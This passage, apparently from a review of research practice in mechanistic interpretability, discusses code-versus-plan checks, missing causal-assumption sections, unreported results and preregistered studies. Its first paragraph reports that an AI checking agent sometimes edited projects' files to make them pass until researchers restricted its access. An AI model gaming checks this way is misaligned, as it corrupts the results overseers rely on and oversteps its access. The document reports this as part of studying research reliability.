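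In seven of the 30 projects, the code didn't match the plan or the stated methods. This figure combines human and AI work, and a project had to pass each check in all three runs of the checking agent, which makes false alarms more likely. In early trials, the agent also sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. Checking released code also can't reveal an experiment that the researchers ran and left out.

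In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) searched ten papers, not chosen at random, for a section stating the assumptions under which the evidence would show that a mechanism causes a behaviour. None had one, and five used a score such as faithfulness as evidence of a cause without discussing those assumptions. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the people who classified those papers saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have seen such a section.

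Comparing papers with their earlier public drafts might help find unreported results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a study from outside interpretability, did this for some of the published empirical studies that its AI agents reanalysed. One draft included a non-significant test that the published version left out, and the result was again not significant when the agents repeated the test. The paper warns that this doesn't establish selective reporting, because analyses can change during peer review and journals limit space. Interpretability researchers often post drafts too, so the same comparison is possible in their field.

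### Preregistered interpretability studies

Preregistration came late to research on language models. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found only four papers on language processing that mentioned it. A few interpretability studies have since tried it, and several have published results that their authors did not want:

- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) predicted a geometric pattern among sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma and found the reverse.
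- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on which rules a model retains during training, lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. Of the seven results that it had named in advance as refutations and could test, two occurred.
- *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports two verdicts that its authors "would have preferred not to fire".
- *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on flaws in the tests used to score feature labels, lists the analyses that it had not preregistered.

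These studies kept their plans in their own project files, where researchers can set the dates themselves, whereas a public registry adds its own time stamp. Researchers can also try an experiment on a small model in minutes before they register it, which a drug company can't do with a trial. Publishing failed predictions is some evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't search private files for plans that never became papers.
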